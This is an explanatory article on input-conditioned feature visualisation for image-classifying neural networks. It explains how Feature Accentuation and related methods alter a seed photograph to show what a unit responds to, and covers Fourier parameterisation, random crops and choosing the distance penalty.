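# Input-conditioned feature visualisation for neural network vision models

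## What a unit responds to in one particular image

Input-conditioned feature visualisation is a family of techniques for studying neural networks that process images. A vision network computes hundreds of thousands of numbers from every photograph, and hardly any of them are labelled. The techniques take one of those numbers and one photograph, and change the photograph until a person can see what in it drives the number. They are called "input-conditioned" because the result depends on the photograph. There are two main methods. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, run a long optimisation that starts from the photograph. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, use pullbacks, which carry a unit's preferred direction back to the pixels in one or a few backward passes. Both methods respond to difficulties that researchers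 had encountered by 2017.

### Units, features and gradients

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A vision network passes this list through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. In a convolutional network, the kind most of this research examines, a layer holds a set of small filters. Each filter slides across the layer's input and computes a number at every position for how well the local pattern matches the filter. The grid of numbers from one filter is called a channel. Between layers of filters, the network applies a simple non-linear step, usually the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

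The last layer produces one class score, or logit, for each of the network's categories. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually have a thousand categories. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) gave the standard rough description of how a network reaches these scores, in which early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees.

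A unit is any single number of this kind: a neuron (one channel at one position), a channel's average over all positions, or a class score. Combinations of units matter too. Write f_l(x) for the list of all numbers that layer l computes from the image x. This list is a point in a space with one axis per unit, the layer's activation space. A feature is a direction v in that space, and the image's response to it is a dot product:

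f_v(x) = f_l(x) · v

When v has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else, the formula picks out a single unit.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly excited individual units, then did the same for random directions, and found recognisable themes in both sets. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, reported that in their experience random directions often make sense to a viewer, but less often than single units do. Even a single unit can respond to different kinds of things. One unit in the middle of InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network also called GoogLeNet, responds to cat faces, foxes and car bodies, so knowing that it fired for a photograph isn't enough to tell what it responded to there.

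The forward pass computes the response from the pixels upwards. The backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse and uses the chain rule to compute how fast the response would change if each input number changed slightly. These rates form the gradient, ∇f_v(x), which has one entry for every colour value of every pixel and so has the same shape as the image. Training also uses the backward pass, but it computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights and adjusts those, whereas visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

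### Where and what

Hamblin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of an iguana that raises several class scores in InceptionV1 at once. For each score, one can ask which aspects of the animal or its surroundings are responsible.

An attribution map is the usual answer. This is a heatmap over the photograph that marks the pixels or regions that mattered for a unit's response. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced a very simple version, and reasoned their way to it from a linear model. If a class score were just w · x + b, with one fixed weight per pixel value, then the size of each weight would show how much that pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one given image x₀ a straight-line approximation holds:

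f_v(x) ≈ f_v(x₀) + ∇f_v(x₀) · (x − x₀)

The gradient therefore replaces the weights for this image only. Simonyan and colleagues computed it with a single backward pass, took the absolute value of each entry, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and displayed the result as a map.

Such maps carry information about location. Simonyan and colleagues used the highest-valued pixels and a colour-based segmentation method to outline the object, drew a box around it, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, with a network trained only on class labels. The winner, which was trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9%.

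As Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) observe at the start of *ConEx*, heatmaps show where a model attends but not what it perceives there. Two class scores might both highlight the same patch of an iguana's skin, one because of its colour and the other because of its scales, and the two heatmaps would look alike. Taking absolute values makes this worse, since it discards whether a pixel should become lighter or darker to raise the score. Sometimes even the location is doubtful. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) repeats a warning from Adebayo and colleagues (2018) that some methods produce similar-looking maps after the network's parameters are replaced with random ones. Such maps can hardly depend much on what the network learned.

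The other established tool deals with the "what". Activation maximisation changes an image by gradient steps so that a chosen unit responds more strongly. The idea goes back at least to Erhan and colleagues in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues applied it to ImageNet classes. They searched for the image that maximises

f_v(x) − λ‖x‖²

where the second term is a regulariser: it penalises large pixel values, and λ sets how heavily. They began from an all-zero image and added the average training image back at the end. For v they chose the raw class score and avoided the softmax probability, because an optimiser can push a probability up merely by pushing the other classes down. The resulting pictures show several aspects of a class jumbled together in one frame.

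Images generated from random noise can reveal a lot about what a unit responds to in general. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated dumbbells this way, the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached, presumably because the training photographs had rarely shown one without the other. It would have been hard to separate the two by searching existing photographs. Olah and colleagues count this among the main arguments for optimisation, which can distinguish what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause.

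The method yields one exemplar per class, and the iguana image plays no part in computing any of them. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that a class image "is not specific to any particular image". Repeating the search seldom helps because, according to Hamblin and colleagues, it mostly reaches an optimum that looks much the same. Olah and colleagues obtained some variety by adding a term that makes several images differ from one another while all of them excite the same unit. For a unit that responds to balls, this produced several types of ball, but the viewer must still guess which type, if any, the unit is responding to in a particular photograph.

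Maximisation also misses features whose absence makes a unit fire. *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that the image with the highest response will contain as little of such a feature as possible, so the paper also searches for the image that minimises the unit's response.

The heatmap is therefore specific to the iguana photograph but doesn't show what the unit responds to in it. The exemplar does show something the unit responds to, but isn't tied to any particular photograph. Hamblin and colleagues note that people use heatmaps far more often in practice, because the cases that need explaining tend to be particular images, such as one that the network has misclassified.

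### Starting from the photograph

An obvious way to get both is to start activation maximisation from a real photograph, called the seed image, instead of noise. The changes to the photograph should then show what the unit responds to in it.

A similar technique first reached a wide public as art. In June 2015 Mordvintsev and colleagues fed a photograph to a network, chose a layer, and enhanced whatever that layer had detected. Two weeks later they released the code in *DeepDream* (2015), and the technique became known by that name. Low layers add strokes and simple ornaments, while high layers add whole objects. In their examples, a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more bird-like. This strengthened the network's response to birds, so the next step made the cloud look even more like one.

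Olah and colleagues give the DeepDream objective as the sum of the squares of the numbers in a layer, ‖f_l(x)‖². Its gradient is twice the gradient of f_v(x) with v set to f_l(x). The direction to climb in is therefore the layer's current response, which changes at every step, and the units that already respond most strongly get the strongest push.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, turned the same idea into a more controlled instrument, which they called caricaturisation. They write Φ(x) for a layer's response to an image and fix the target once, from the untouched photograph:

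Φ₀ = max(0, Φ(x₀))

The maximum, taken unit by unit, keeps everything that is active in the photograph and sets the rest to zero. The search then starts from x₀ itself and minimises the loss

−Φ(x) · Φ₀ / ‖Φ₀‖²

together with two penalties, one on extreme pixel values and one on differences between neighbouring pixels. At the start this loss equals exactly −1, and it reaches −2 when the response along the original pattern has doubled. Unlike in DeepDream, the direction stays put, so a pattern that appears halfway through cannot become part of the target.

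They applied this to a photograph of a red fox, layer by layer, in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Enhancing the first block of layers only saturated the colours. Enhancing the second convolutional layer, whose units each depend on a patch 27 pixels wide, exaggerated long, linear structures. The fourth, with patches of 107 pixels, exaggerated round ones. The fifth, with patches of 139 pixels, made the fox's head appear. The fully connected layers, whose units depend on the entire image, produced mixtures of fox heads, several of them in the background, where the photograph had none.

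Up to the fifth layer, this is close to what is needed in the iguana case, because the picture shows which patterns in this fox a stage of the network responds to. The evidence consists of example pictures that Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye, though other test images and a deeper VGG network gave similar results. A caricature exaggerates everything active in a layer at once, so it cannot isolate one unit. The two penalties discourage images that look unnatural in general, but neither measures the distance from x₀, so nothing brings the search back towards this fox once it has left the starting point.

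### Two ways for plain ascent to fail

One way to study a single unit is to start from a photograph and repeatedly add a small multiple of ∇f_v(x) to the image. Hamblin and colleagues describe two typical outcomes for ordinary networks, and neither explains what the unit responds to in the photograph.

If nothing limits the changes to the image, new patterns spread all over it. The extra fox heads are a mild example. In the DeepDream pictures, towers and pagodas fill the horizon and insects appear among leaves. Convolutional filters apply at every position, so adding a pattern anywhere, even in empty sky, can raise a channel's average activation. A viewer who sees a pagoda on the horizon cannot tell whether the unit responded to something pagoda-like in the original photograph or the optimisation added it.

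Keeping the altered image close to the original, pixel by pixel, produces an adversarial example. The response rises while the picture hardly changes. An adversarial example is a real image with a small perturbation constructed to change the network's answer. Szegedy and colleagues discovered these in 2013 by searching for the smallest change r to an image x such that x + r falls into a chosen wrong class. They took photographs that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, had classified correctly and made it classify them as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but one network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about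 a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) helped explain why such small changes to an image are enough. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the linear response w · x rises most when every value shifts by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values, so it grows with n even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 the response rises by roughly 1,050 times the average size of a weight. If the signs of the shifts were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical change would be less than three times the root-mean-square weight.

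Deep networks turned out to be linear enough for this to work. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph with one step of this kind at ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. They used the gradient of the training loss, but the procedure is otherwise the same as the ascent described above. An invisible change suits an attacker but fails as an explanation, because the viewer can't see what changed.

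"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" includes a small experiment with a linear classifier trained to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7. The model has no deep layers, and its gradient is exact. Its error rate was 1.6%, and the most damaging perturbation at ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%. To a human eye, that perturbation had no recognisable connection with 3s or 7s. Depth is therefore not the only reason these directions are hard to interpret, since this one was unrecognisable even though it described the model's response exactly.

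Adversarial perturbations remain a problem after a decade of work on attacks and defences, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates. Olah and colleagues found that, in deep networks, unrestrained ascent also fills an image with fine, high-frequency patterns. They trace part of this to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient during the backward pass. They also observed that if the search runs long enough, some of what the unit actually detects tends to appear underneath the noise.

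Starting from a photograph gives much the same result. Satkiewicz and colleagues took ten gradient steps towards chosen classes on ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet network, and obtained mostly noisy, adversarial-looking changes. According to Hamblin and colleagues, before their work ascent from an image had given visually convincing results only when the network had been trained on adversarial examples or when a second, generative network guided the ascent. Training on adversarial examples produces a different network from the one that needed explaining, and adding a generative network makes it hard to know which of the two networks a new detail came from.

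## Feature Accentuation: the optimisation step by step

Hamblin and colleagues posted *Feature Accentuation* in February 2024 and revised it that June. Their method doesn't alter the network or use a generative model. It changes plain ascent from a photograph in three ways: it stores the image as frequencies instead of pixels, crops the image at random and adds noise before every forward pass, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the photograph. Earlier visualisation work had used all three ideas, but the combination was new, and it changes a photograph visibly without filling it with new patterns.

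### The objective

Write x₀ for the seed image, z for the list of frequency values that the program adjusts, and F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform, which turns those values back into pixels. Let τ stand for one random crop with noise. The program looks for the z that makes the following quantity as large as possible, on average over many draws of τ:

f_v(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ ‖f_r(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − f_r(τ(x₀))‖

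The accentuation is the image F⁻¹(z) at the end of the search.

The first term, the activation term, is the response of the chosen unit or feature v to the altered image. The second is the distance penalty. f_r(x) is the list of numbers that some layer r computes, and the double bars measure the straight-line distance between the lists for the altered image and the photograph. The factor λ sets the weight of this penalty. Layer r can differ from the layer that contains v. In the largest experiment of *Feature Accentuation*, v was a class score at the end of InceptionV1 and r was mixed3a, a fairly early block of the same network.

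Both images go through the same τ, a detail Hamblin and colleagues single out as new. If the altered image and the photograph were cropped differently, the penalty would mostly measure the difference in framing.

### One iteration

Take the iguana photograph and the class score for "terrapin", a kind of turtle, which is one of the paper's own examples. Before the search starts, the program computes the Fourier transform of the photograph. This rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes, in every orientation. Each wave has one complex number, called a coefficient. The size of the number (its magnitude) gives the strength of the wave, and its angle (its phase) gives the position of the crests. Then the program repeats these steps:

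1. It turns the current coefficients back into pixels.
2. It makes 16 copies of the image. From each copy it cuts out a random box, scales the box up and adds fresh noise. It does the same to the original photograph, with the same boxes and the same noise.
3. The network processes the crops. The program reads the terrapin score for each altered crop, and the mixed3a activations for each altered crop and its partner from the photograph.
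4. For each pair it subtracts λ times the distance from the score, then averages the 16 results into a single number.
5. A backward pass computes how that number would change with every coefficient. The chain rule runs through the network, the crop and the inverse Fourier transform.
6. An optimiser called Adam adjusts the coefficients.

Adam keeps a running average of each coefficient's slope and another of the squared slope, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A coefficient with a small but steady slope therefore changes by about as much per step as one with a large slope, and the learning rate sets the size of that change. In the first iteration, the altered crops and their partners are identical, so the penalty is zero and only the terrapin score affects how the image changes. The program returns the image after 100 iterations.

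### Why the frequencies have weights

The frequency representation lets the designer decide which kinds of change happen quickly. Like Olah and colleagues before them, Hamblin and colleagues multiply each coefficient by a fixed weight before the inverse transform:

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and w is larger for low frequencies than for high ones. The optimisation begins exactly at the photograph only if z starts at F(x₀) divided by w.

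The weights don't forbid any image. As long as none of them is zero, every picture remains reachable and the objective assigns it the same value as before, so the peaks are where they always were. The difference lies in the route. Let c = z ⊙ w be the coefficients of the picture itself, and let g be the slope of the objective with respect to one of them. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the matching entry of z is wg. A plain gradient step with learning rate η changes that entry by ηwg, and multiplying by w again gives the change in the picture:

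Δc = ηw²g

Suppose the weights are inversely proportional to frequency. A wave that repeats twice across the image then has 50 times the weight of one that repeats 100 times, and for equal slopes it grows 2,500 times as fast under plain gradient ascent. Adam largely evens out the slopes, which removes one factor of w and reduces the ratio to about 50. If all the weights were 1, plain gradient ascent would follow the same path as in pixel space, apart from an overall step size, because the Fourier transform only rotates the axes.

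The path the optimisation takes matters because a deep network's response has many peaks, and gradient ascent stops at whichever one it climbs. Some of these peaks are adversarial and lie very close to the photograph. When broad shapes grow faster than fine patterns, the image tends to leave the area around the photograph before the fine patterns build up, and it ends on a different peak. *Feature Accentuation* describes this in terms of basins of attraction, the regions from which the search leads to a given optimum.

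Reshaping the gradient stops the optimiser from amplifying high frequencies but still lets them appear in the image if the gradient consistently points towards them, as *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) explains. Blurring the image after each step would also hold back fine noise, but it would remove real edges too.

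### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

Fel and colleagues also found that the weights fail on a vision transformer (ViT), a kind of network that cuts the image into patches and passes information between them. They generated 10 visualisations from noise for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the average spectrum had much more energy in the high frequencies than real ImageNet photographs have. They did not see this problem in older networks such as VGG, and adding more random transformations did not fix it.

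Their remedy, MACO, writes each coefficient in polar form,

z = r·e^(iφ)

and lets the optimiser change only the phase φ. The magnitude r stays at its average over a large set of natural images. This halves the number of values to optimise and makes a pile-up of high frequencies impossible. Fel and colleagues justify the choice with psychophysics experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. They compared the two parameterisations on 500 visualisations per network, one for each of 500 classes, and gave the pictures to six other classifiers. For images made with a ResNetV2, VGG16 recognised the intended class in 90% of the MACO pictures and 20% of the Fourier ones.

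Hamblin and colleagues also tried MACO for accentuation. They replaced its average ImageNet magnitudes with those of the seed image so that optimisation could start from that image, and compared the result with Fourier and pixel versions in InceptionV1. Optimising pixels produced adversarial noise. The Fourier and MACO versions both made visible, meaningful changes, but the MACO images were slightly noisier and had less contrast. Hamblin and colleagues believe MACO is over-constrained in this setting.

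Some arithmetic supports them. The squared magnitudes of an image's waves add up to its total contrast, meaning the variance of its pixel values. If every magnitude keeps the value it had in the photograph, the total contrast cannot rise, so strengthening the scales on the iguana's back makes detail fainter somewhere else. This is harmless when the search begins from noise, since nothing in the picture needs to be preserved. But an accentuation is supposed to exaggerate one part of a photograph and leave the rest alone, and keeping the total contrast fixed makes that difficult.

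The comparison rests on a handful of example pictures. For each parameterisation, Hamblin and colleagues generated accentuations at six values of λ from 0.05 to 10 and picked the most natural-looking one. This gives each parameterisation its best chance, but the judgement is by eye. They recommend Fourier for most purposes and consider MACO an option for deeper networks.

### Crops, noise and the learning rate

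Random crops weaken adversarial patterns, which depend on many tiny changes, each at exactly the right pixel. When a crop moves and enlarges the image, many of these changes no longer line up and their effects partly cancel. Averaging over crops therefore favours patterns that raise the response at many positions and sizes.

Fel and colleagues tested the effect of the random crops, the noise and a final transparency mask in a FlexiViT, a transformer. Their full method reached an average class score of 5.12. Without these three components, the score rose to 11.7, but the images were further from natural photographs. Their FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images, rose from 211 to about 325. Most of the change came from removing the crops.

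Crop size also matters for accentuation. A small box acts as a zoom, so both terms of the objective produce local edits and the details become crisper. Hamblin and colleagues found that small boxes alone scatter tiny hallucinations across the image. In a 224-pixel image, a box with sides 5% as long as the image's is only about 11 pixels across. The network receives only the enlarged box, so a miniature terrapin head drawn there raises the score as effectively as a full-sized one would, even though the viewer wants to know about the uncropped photograph.

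Hamblin and colleagues solve this by using the full range of box sizes in every iteration, from 0.05 to 0.99 of the image's dimensions. If the sizes are spread evenly, only three or four of the 16 boxes are narrower than a quarter of the image. Miniature details contribute little to the objective in the larger boxes, while the smaller boxes still sharpen the picture. They also place the boxes uniformly over the image, whereas MACO's original scheme favoured the centre.

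The noise is mild by comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. That is still roughly three times the average distortion in Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples. Hamblin and colleagues report that accentuation also works well without noise. Adding noise tends to concentrate the changes in fewer areas, but with a lot of noise the penalty dominates the optimisation and the photograph doesn't change.

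With a learning rate that works from noise, an optimisation that starts from a photograph may lose its resemblance to the photograph in the first few steps and never recover it. Hamblin and colleagues show this with a "hummingbird" accentuation at two learning rates, where only the smaller one keeps the seed image recognisable. MACO, for example, adjusts angles, and its published learning rate is 1.0. An optimiser of Adam's type moves each value by roughly the learning rate in its first step, which here is about one radian, or 57 degrees. Shifting every wave by one radian, forwards or backwards at random, does no harm to random noise, but it would leave a photograph with a correlation of only about 0.54 with the original.

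These are the published settings for the two kinds of accentuation, next to those for MACO from noise:

| Setting | *Feature Accentuation*, class scores | *Feature Accentuation*, single neurons | Fel and colleagues, MACO from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 100 | 256 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | NAdam, a variant of Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Crop size | 0.05 to 0.99 | at least 0.6 | 0.25 on average |
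| Noise | Gaussian and uniform, 0.02 | Gaussian and uniform | uniform, between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| λ | 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 | 0.1 | no penalty |
| Penalty layer | mixed3a | mixed3a | no penalty |

The class-score settings come from an experiment with 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, each accentuated towards its own class at all five values of λ. Hamblin and colleagues found that the same settings, apart from λ and the penalty layer, generally give good results.

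### Changing the target

Everything in the loop except f_v stays the same when the question changes, though a single neuron needs larger crops.

To diagnose a mistake, one can use the score of the class that the network wrongly chose as the target for accentuation. When InceptionV1 misclassified a barber shop as a truck, accentuation turned the shop's wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In an archery photograph that it had labelled a chainsaw, the orange tips of the arrows resembled the handle and the grey shafts resembled the blade. These pictures are persuasive, but they do not prove that the curtain caused the error. One could test that by covering it up.

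For a channel, f_v is the channel's average activation, so a pattern contributes to f_v wherever it occurs in the photograph. Accentuating one channel in several photographs shows the different forms of the pattern it responds to, which a single image optimised from noise can't show.

A single neuron depends on a limited window of the input. A small crop can move the relevant part of the photograph out of that window and another part into it, so the optimiser would be working on the wrong region. This is presumably why Hamblin and colleagues say that neurons need a larger minimum crop, 0.6. They used it for 50 units in mixed4e, a later block of InceptionV1. They maximised each neuron at the position that matched the image region they wanted to explain, and applied the penalty to the whole of mixed3a.

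The optimisation works the same way for an arbitrary direction v, such as a concept vector. CRAFT finds concept vectors by collecting a layer's activations for many image patches and factorising them into a small set of non-negative components, each of which is a direction. Fel and colleagues visualised CRAFT concepts of a ResNet50 starting from noise, and *Feature Accentuation* lists concept directions among its possible targets.

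The target can also be something outside the network, such as brain activity. Prince, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, changed photographs to raise a model's predicted response for groups of voxels, the small volumes in which a brain scanner records activity. A related project, *Interpreting distributed population codes with feature-accentuated visual encoding models*, fitted such models to the Natural Scenes Dataset before applying the method. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, extended the work to neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system.

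Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, took the target from the photograph itself. They wanted to study images that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time, so that its response ends up slightly below zero. Maximising the unit would only show what excites it. Instead they computed how much each number h in an earlier layer contributes to the response:

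S = ∇_h f_v(x₀) ⊙ h

Positive entries of S push the response up and negative entries push it down. They separated the two groups and made one accentuation for each, so one photograph yields a picture of what excites the unit and another of what inhibits it. With S now standing for the group in question, they maximised

(f_l(x) · S) · cos(f_l(x), S)^p

The cosine factor is highest, at 1, for images whose activations have the same proportions as the entries of S. The formula contains no distance penalty. The crops cover between 90% and 99% of the image.

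Hamblin, Saha and colleagues used MACO's phase parameterisation to make these pictures for InceptionV1, although most of the same researchers had preferred the Fourier parameterisation for that network. The right parameterisation seems to depend on the task as well as the depth of the network.

### Other networks and the Faccent library

Hamblin and colleagues repeated the procedure on AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18. They chose λ separately for each network, measured the penalty at the ReLU layer closest to a quarter of the way through the network, and kept all other settings the same as for class scores. The example pictures show recognisable changes in all four networks, which suggests that the method needs little retuning. But these are convolutional networks from 2012 to 2016, and none is as deep as the ResNet50V2 on which Fel and colleagues found the Fourier weights inadequate.

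The objective only requires a response with a gradient, so it would apply unchanged to transformers, but most published feature visualisations of transformers start from noise. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that activation maximisation gave usable images for units in the feed-forward layers, but no interpretable ones for the keys, queries and values, the numbers with which patches exchange information. In *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025) also started from noise, but they maximised the probability that each patch takes the same route through a modular network as it did in a given photograph, which is closer to an input-conditioned method. Even visualisation from noise remains an unsolved problem. The abstract of *VITAL* (2025) describes the output of current methods as often unrecognisable, with repeated patterns and artefacts.

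Features from sparse autoencoders would also be natural targets. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, which could serve as v. Researchers have generally shown these features in other ways. *SALVE* (2025) illustrates the features of a ResNet-18 and a ViT with heatmaps over photographs, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses similar example images. Accentuations could also show what a feature responds to inside the highlighted region.

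Hamblin and colleagues released Faccent, an open-source library that implements the method. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues used it in their work on inhibition and give its licence as Apache 2.0, which permits free reuse. Faccent extends Lucent, a PyTorch version of Google's Lucid library. Lucent users specify a channel with a string such as "mixed4a:476", which means channel 476 of layer mixed4a. Lucent's package, *torch lucent*, is still labelled "pre-alpha" in its description. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded a code update in March 2025 and 21 open issues, and did not list the project as archived.

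## Holding the result to the image: distance penalties and masks

Frequency weights and random crops make the changes to a photograph visible, but they don't keep those changes close to what the photograph already contains. Without the distance penalty (λ = 0), accentuations drift far from the seed image. How well the penalty limits this drift depends mainly on the layer used to measure the distance.

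### Why the distance is not measured in pixels

Hamblin and colleagues compare the two images at a hidden layer of the network, whereas many earlier methods for altering photographs compared them pixel by pixel. They wanted the network to process the altered image much as it processes the photograph, and a pixel distance doesn't measure that. It also doesn't account for patterns, a limitation they illustrate with three grey images.

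Suppose one image has the value 0.50 at all n pixels, another has 0.52 at all of them, and a third alternates between the two values in vertical stripes one pixel wide. The plain images differ by 0.02 at every pixel, so the distance between them is √(n × 0.02²), or 0.020√n. The striped image differs from each plain image at only half the pixels, so its distance from each is √(n/2 × 0.02²), or about 0.014√n. By pixel distance, the striped image is therefore closer to each plain image than the plain images are to each other. For images 224 pixels square, √n is 224, so the striped image is about 3.2 from each plain image, and the plain images are about 4.5 apart.

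A person would group the images differently. The plain greys look almost identical, while the stripes stand out.

The early layers of a vision network group them as a person would, because many of their filters respond to edges. The simplest edge filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. It returns zero everywhere on both plain images, and alternates between +0.02 and −0.02 on the stripes:

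| Pair of images | Distance in pixels | Distance after the edge filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 0.50 and plain 0.52 | 0.020√n | 0 |
| Stripes and either plain image | 0.014√n | 0.020√n |

Hamblin and colleagues found the same grouping in the early layers of a trained network, where the striped image was far from both plain ones.

This explains a flaw in accentuations made with a pixel penalty. Suppose the altered image may move only a small pixel distance d from the photograph. To a first approximation, the change that raises the response most is

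δ = d · ∇f_v(x₀) / ‖∇f_v(x₀)‖

Every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes a little, in the background as well as on the object. A pixel penalty is no larger for the resulting pattern than for a flat change in brightness of the same overall size. In the experiments of *Feature Accentuation*, pixel penalties left a faint pattern across the whole picture, most noticeably in the background. A penalty in an early hidden layer concentrated the changes on the relevant objects. The background still changed, but smoothly. This may be because changing every pixel from 0.50 to 0.52 incurs no penalty after the edge filter, whereas faint stripes incur a large one.

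Another remedy is to keep measuring in pixels but change the formula for the distance. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, tried this for visual counterfactual explanations, which are small, realistic changes to an image that move a classifier's answer towards a chosen class. They replaced the ordinary distance with the l_p distance,

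‖δ‖_p = (Σ |δ_i|^p)^(1/p)

where p = 2 gives the ordinary one. For a linear response with weights w, the best change at pixel i is proportional to |w_i|^(1/(p−1)), as long as no pixel reaches black or white. A background pixel with a tenth of the object's weight changes a tenth as much when p = 2, but only a hundredth as much when p = 1.5. As p approaches 1, only the pixels with the very largest weights change, and in practice isolated pixels take on extreme colours.

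In one of their examples, which turns a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the changes were on average 78 pixels away from the dog with p = 2 and 3 pixels away with p = 1.5. They also asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge altered versions of 94 images. The judges called 38% of the p = 1.5 versions realistic and 49% subtle yet understandable, compared with 34% and 42% for p = 2. The two settings were about equal at introducing meaningful features of the new class.

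The formula for pixel distance therefore matters, but Boreiko and colleagues obtained these results from a network trained to resist adversarial examples. When they applied the p = 1.5 version to an ordinary ResNet50, the network's confidence in the new class rose but the picture didn't change meaningfully. For ordinary networks, a better pixel distance can't replace the other parts of the method.

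### How deep the penalty layer should be

Hamblin and colleagues tested the penalty at layers of InceptionV1 from the pixels up to mixed5, near the end. The early layers gave similar, good results. Deep layers, though closer to what the network finally uses, brought back the distortions and hallucinations that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and searched for an image that would produce the same activations in one layer as a given photograph. If many different images produce the same activations, the layer has discarded whatever distinguishes them. They repeated the search for every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 ImageNet photographs.

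The first few layers kept almost everything, and the search recovered the photograph. Images recovered from later convolutional layers were blurrier but still faithful. Those from the fully connected layers had similar parts in a different arrangement. For a photograph of a flamingo, the search produced several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. Yet these images matched their targets closely. At the last layer, which holds the thousand class scores, the remaining error averaged 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs.

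A penalty in that layer would therefore hardly increase if the optimiser added a second flamingo to the sky. It would also do little to restrain adversarial noise. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the terms that favour natural-looking images, the search still matched the activations accurately, but the results barely resembled photographs.

The preferred layer, mixed3a, comes directly after the first three convolutional layers of InceptionV1. Its units respond to patterns like curves, small circles and textures, so a new pattern in an empty sky changes their activations. Hamblin and colleagues add that the best penalty layer seems to depend on the target unit's layer. They compared penalty layers mainly by eye, choosing λ for each layer as they had for each parameterisation. They also measured how closely the accentuations' activations matched those of natural photographs of the same class.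 The choice of penalty layer made only a small difference to this match, which was slightly worse for conv2d0 and mixed5a, the earliest and latest layers they measured.

The penalty must compare the same crop of both images, because with mismatched crops even the unaltered photograph would have a positive penalty, and the optimiser could reduce it by making different parts of the picture look alike. Matching crops also apply the penalty at many scales. When a crop enlarges an 11-pixel box to 224 pixels, a faint line one pixel wide becomes about 20 pixels wide, so an early layer can respond to it as a broad shape as well as a fine one.

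### Finding λ

The penalty is λ times the unsquared distance, so it grows at a constant rate as the distance increases. A change to the photograph improves the objective only if it raises the unit's response by more than λ times the distance it moves the activations in the penalty layer. At λ = 2, a change that moves the activations by 3 must raise the response by more than 6. If no change does this, the best image is the photograph itself. If λ is close to zero, the result is almost the same as without a penalty.

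Between these extremes lies what Hamblin and colleagues call the sensitive region, where raising λ gradually turns the unpenalised image back into the photograph. They locate it without looking at any pictures:

1. Make one accentuation at an extremely small λ, 10⁻⁶, and measure its distance from the photograph in the penalty layer. Call this d_max.
2. Make another at an extremely large λ, 10⁶, and call its distance d_min.
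3. Try values in between and compute (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min) for each.

A result near 1 means the penalty has hardly any effect, and one near 0 means the image has hardly changed. Any λ that gives a value clearly between the two is in the sensitive region. In a series that accentuated the iguana towards "terrapin", the distance levelled off at the same values of λ where the picture stopped visibly changing.

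Repeating this search for every photograph would be slow. Hamblin and colleagues therefore ran 50 random images through InceptionV1 and VGG11, accentuated each towards the class with the second-highest score, and plotted the rescaled distance against λ. The location of the sensitive region differed between networks but varied much less between images, so one search per network and penalty layer is enough for many photographs.

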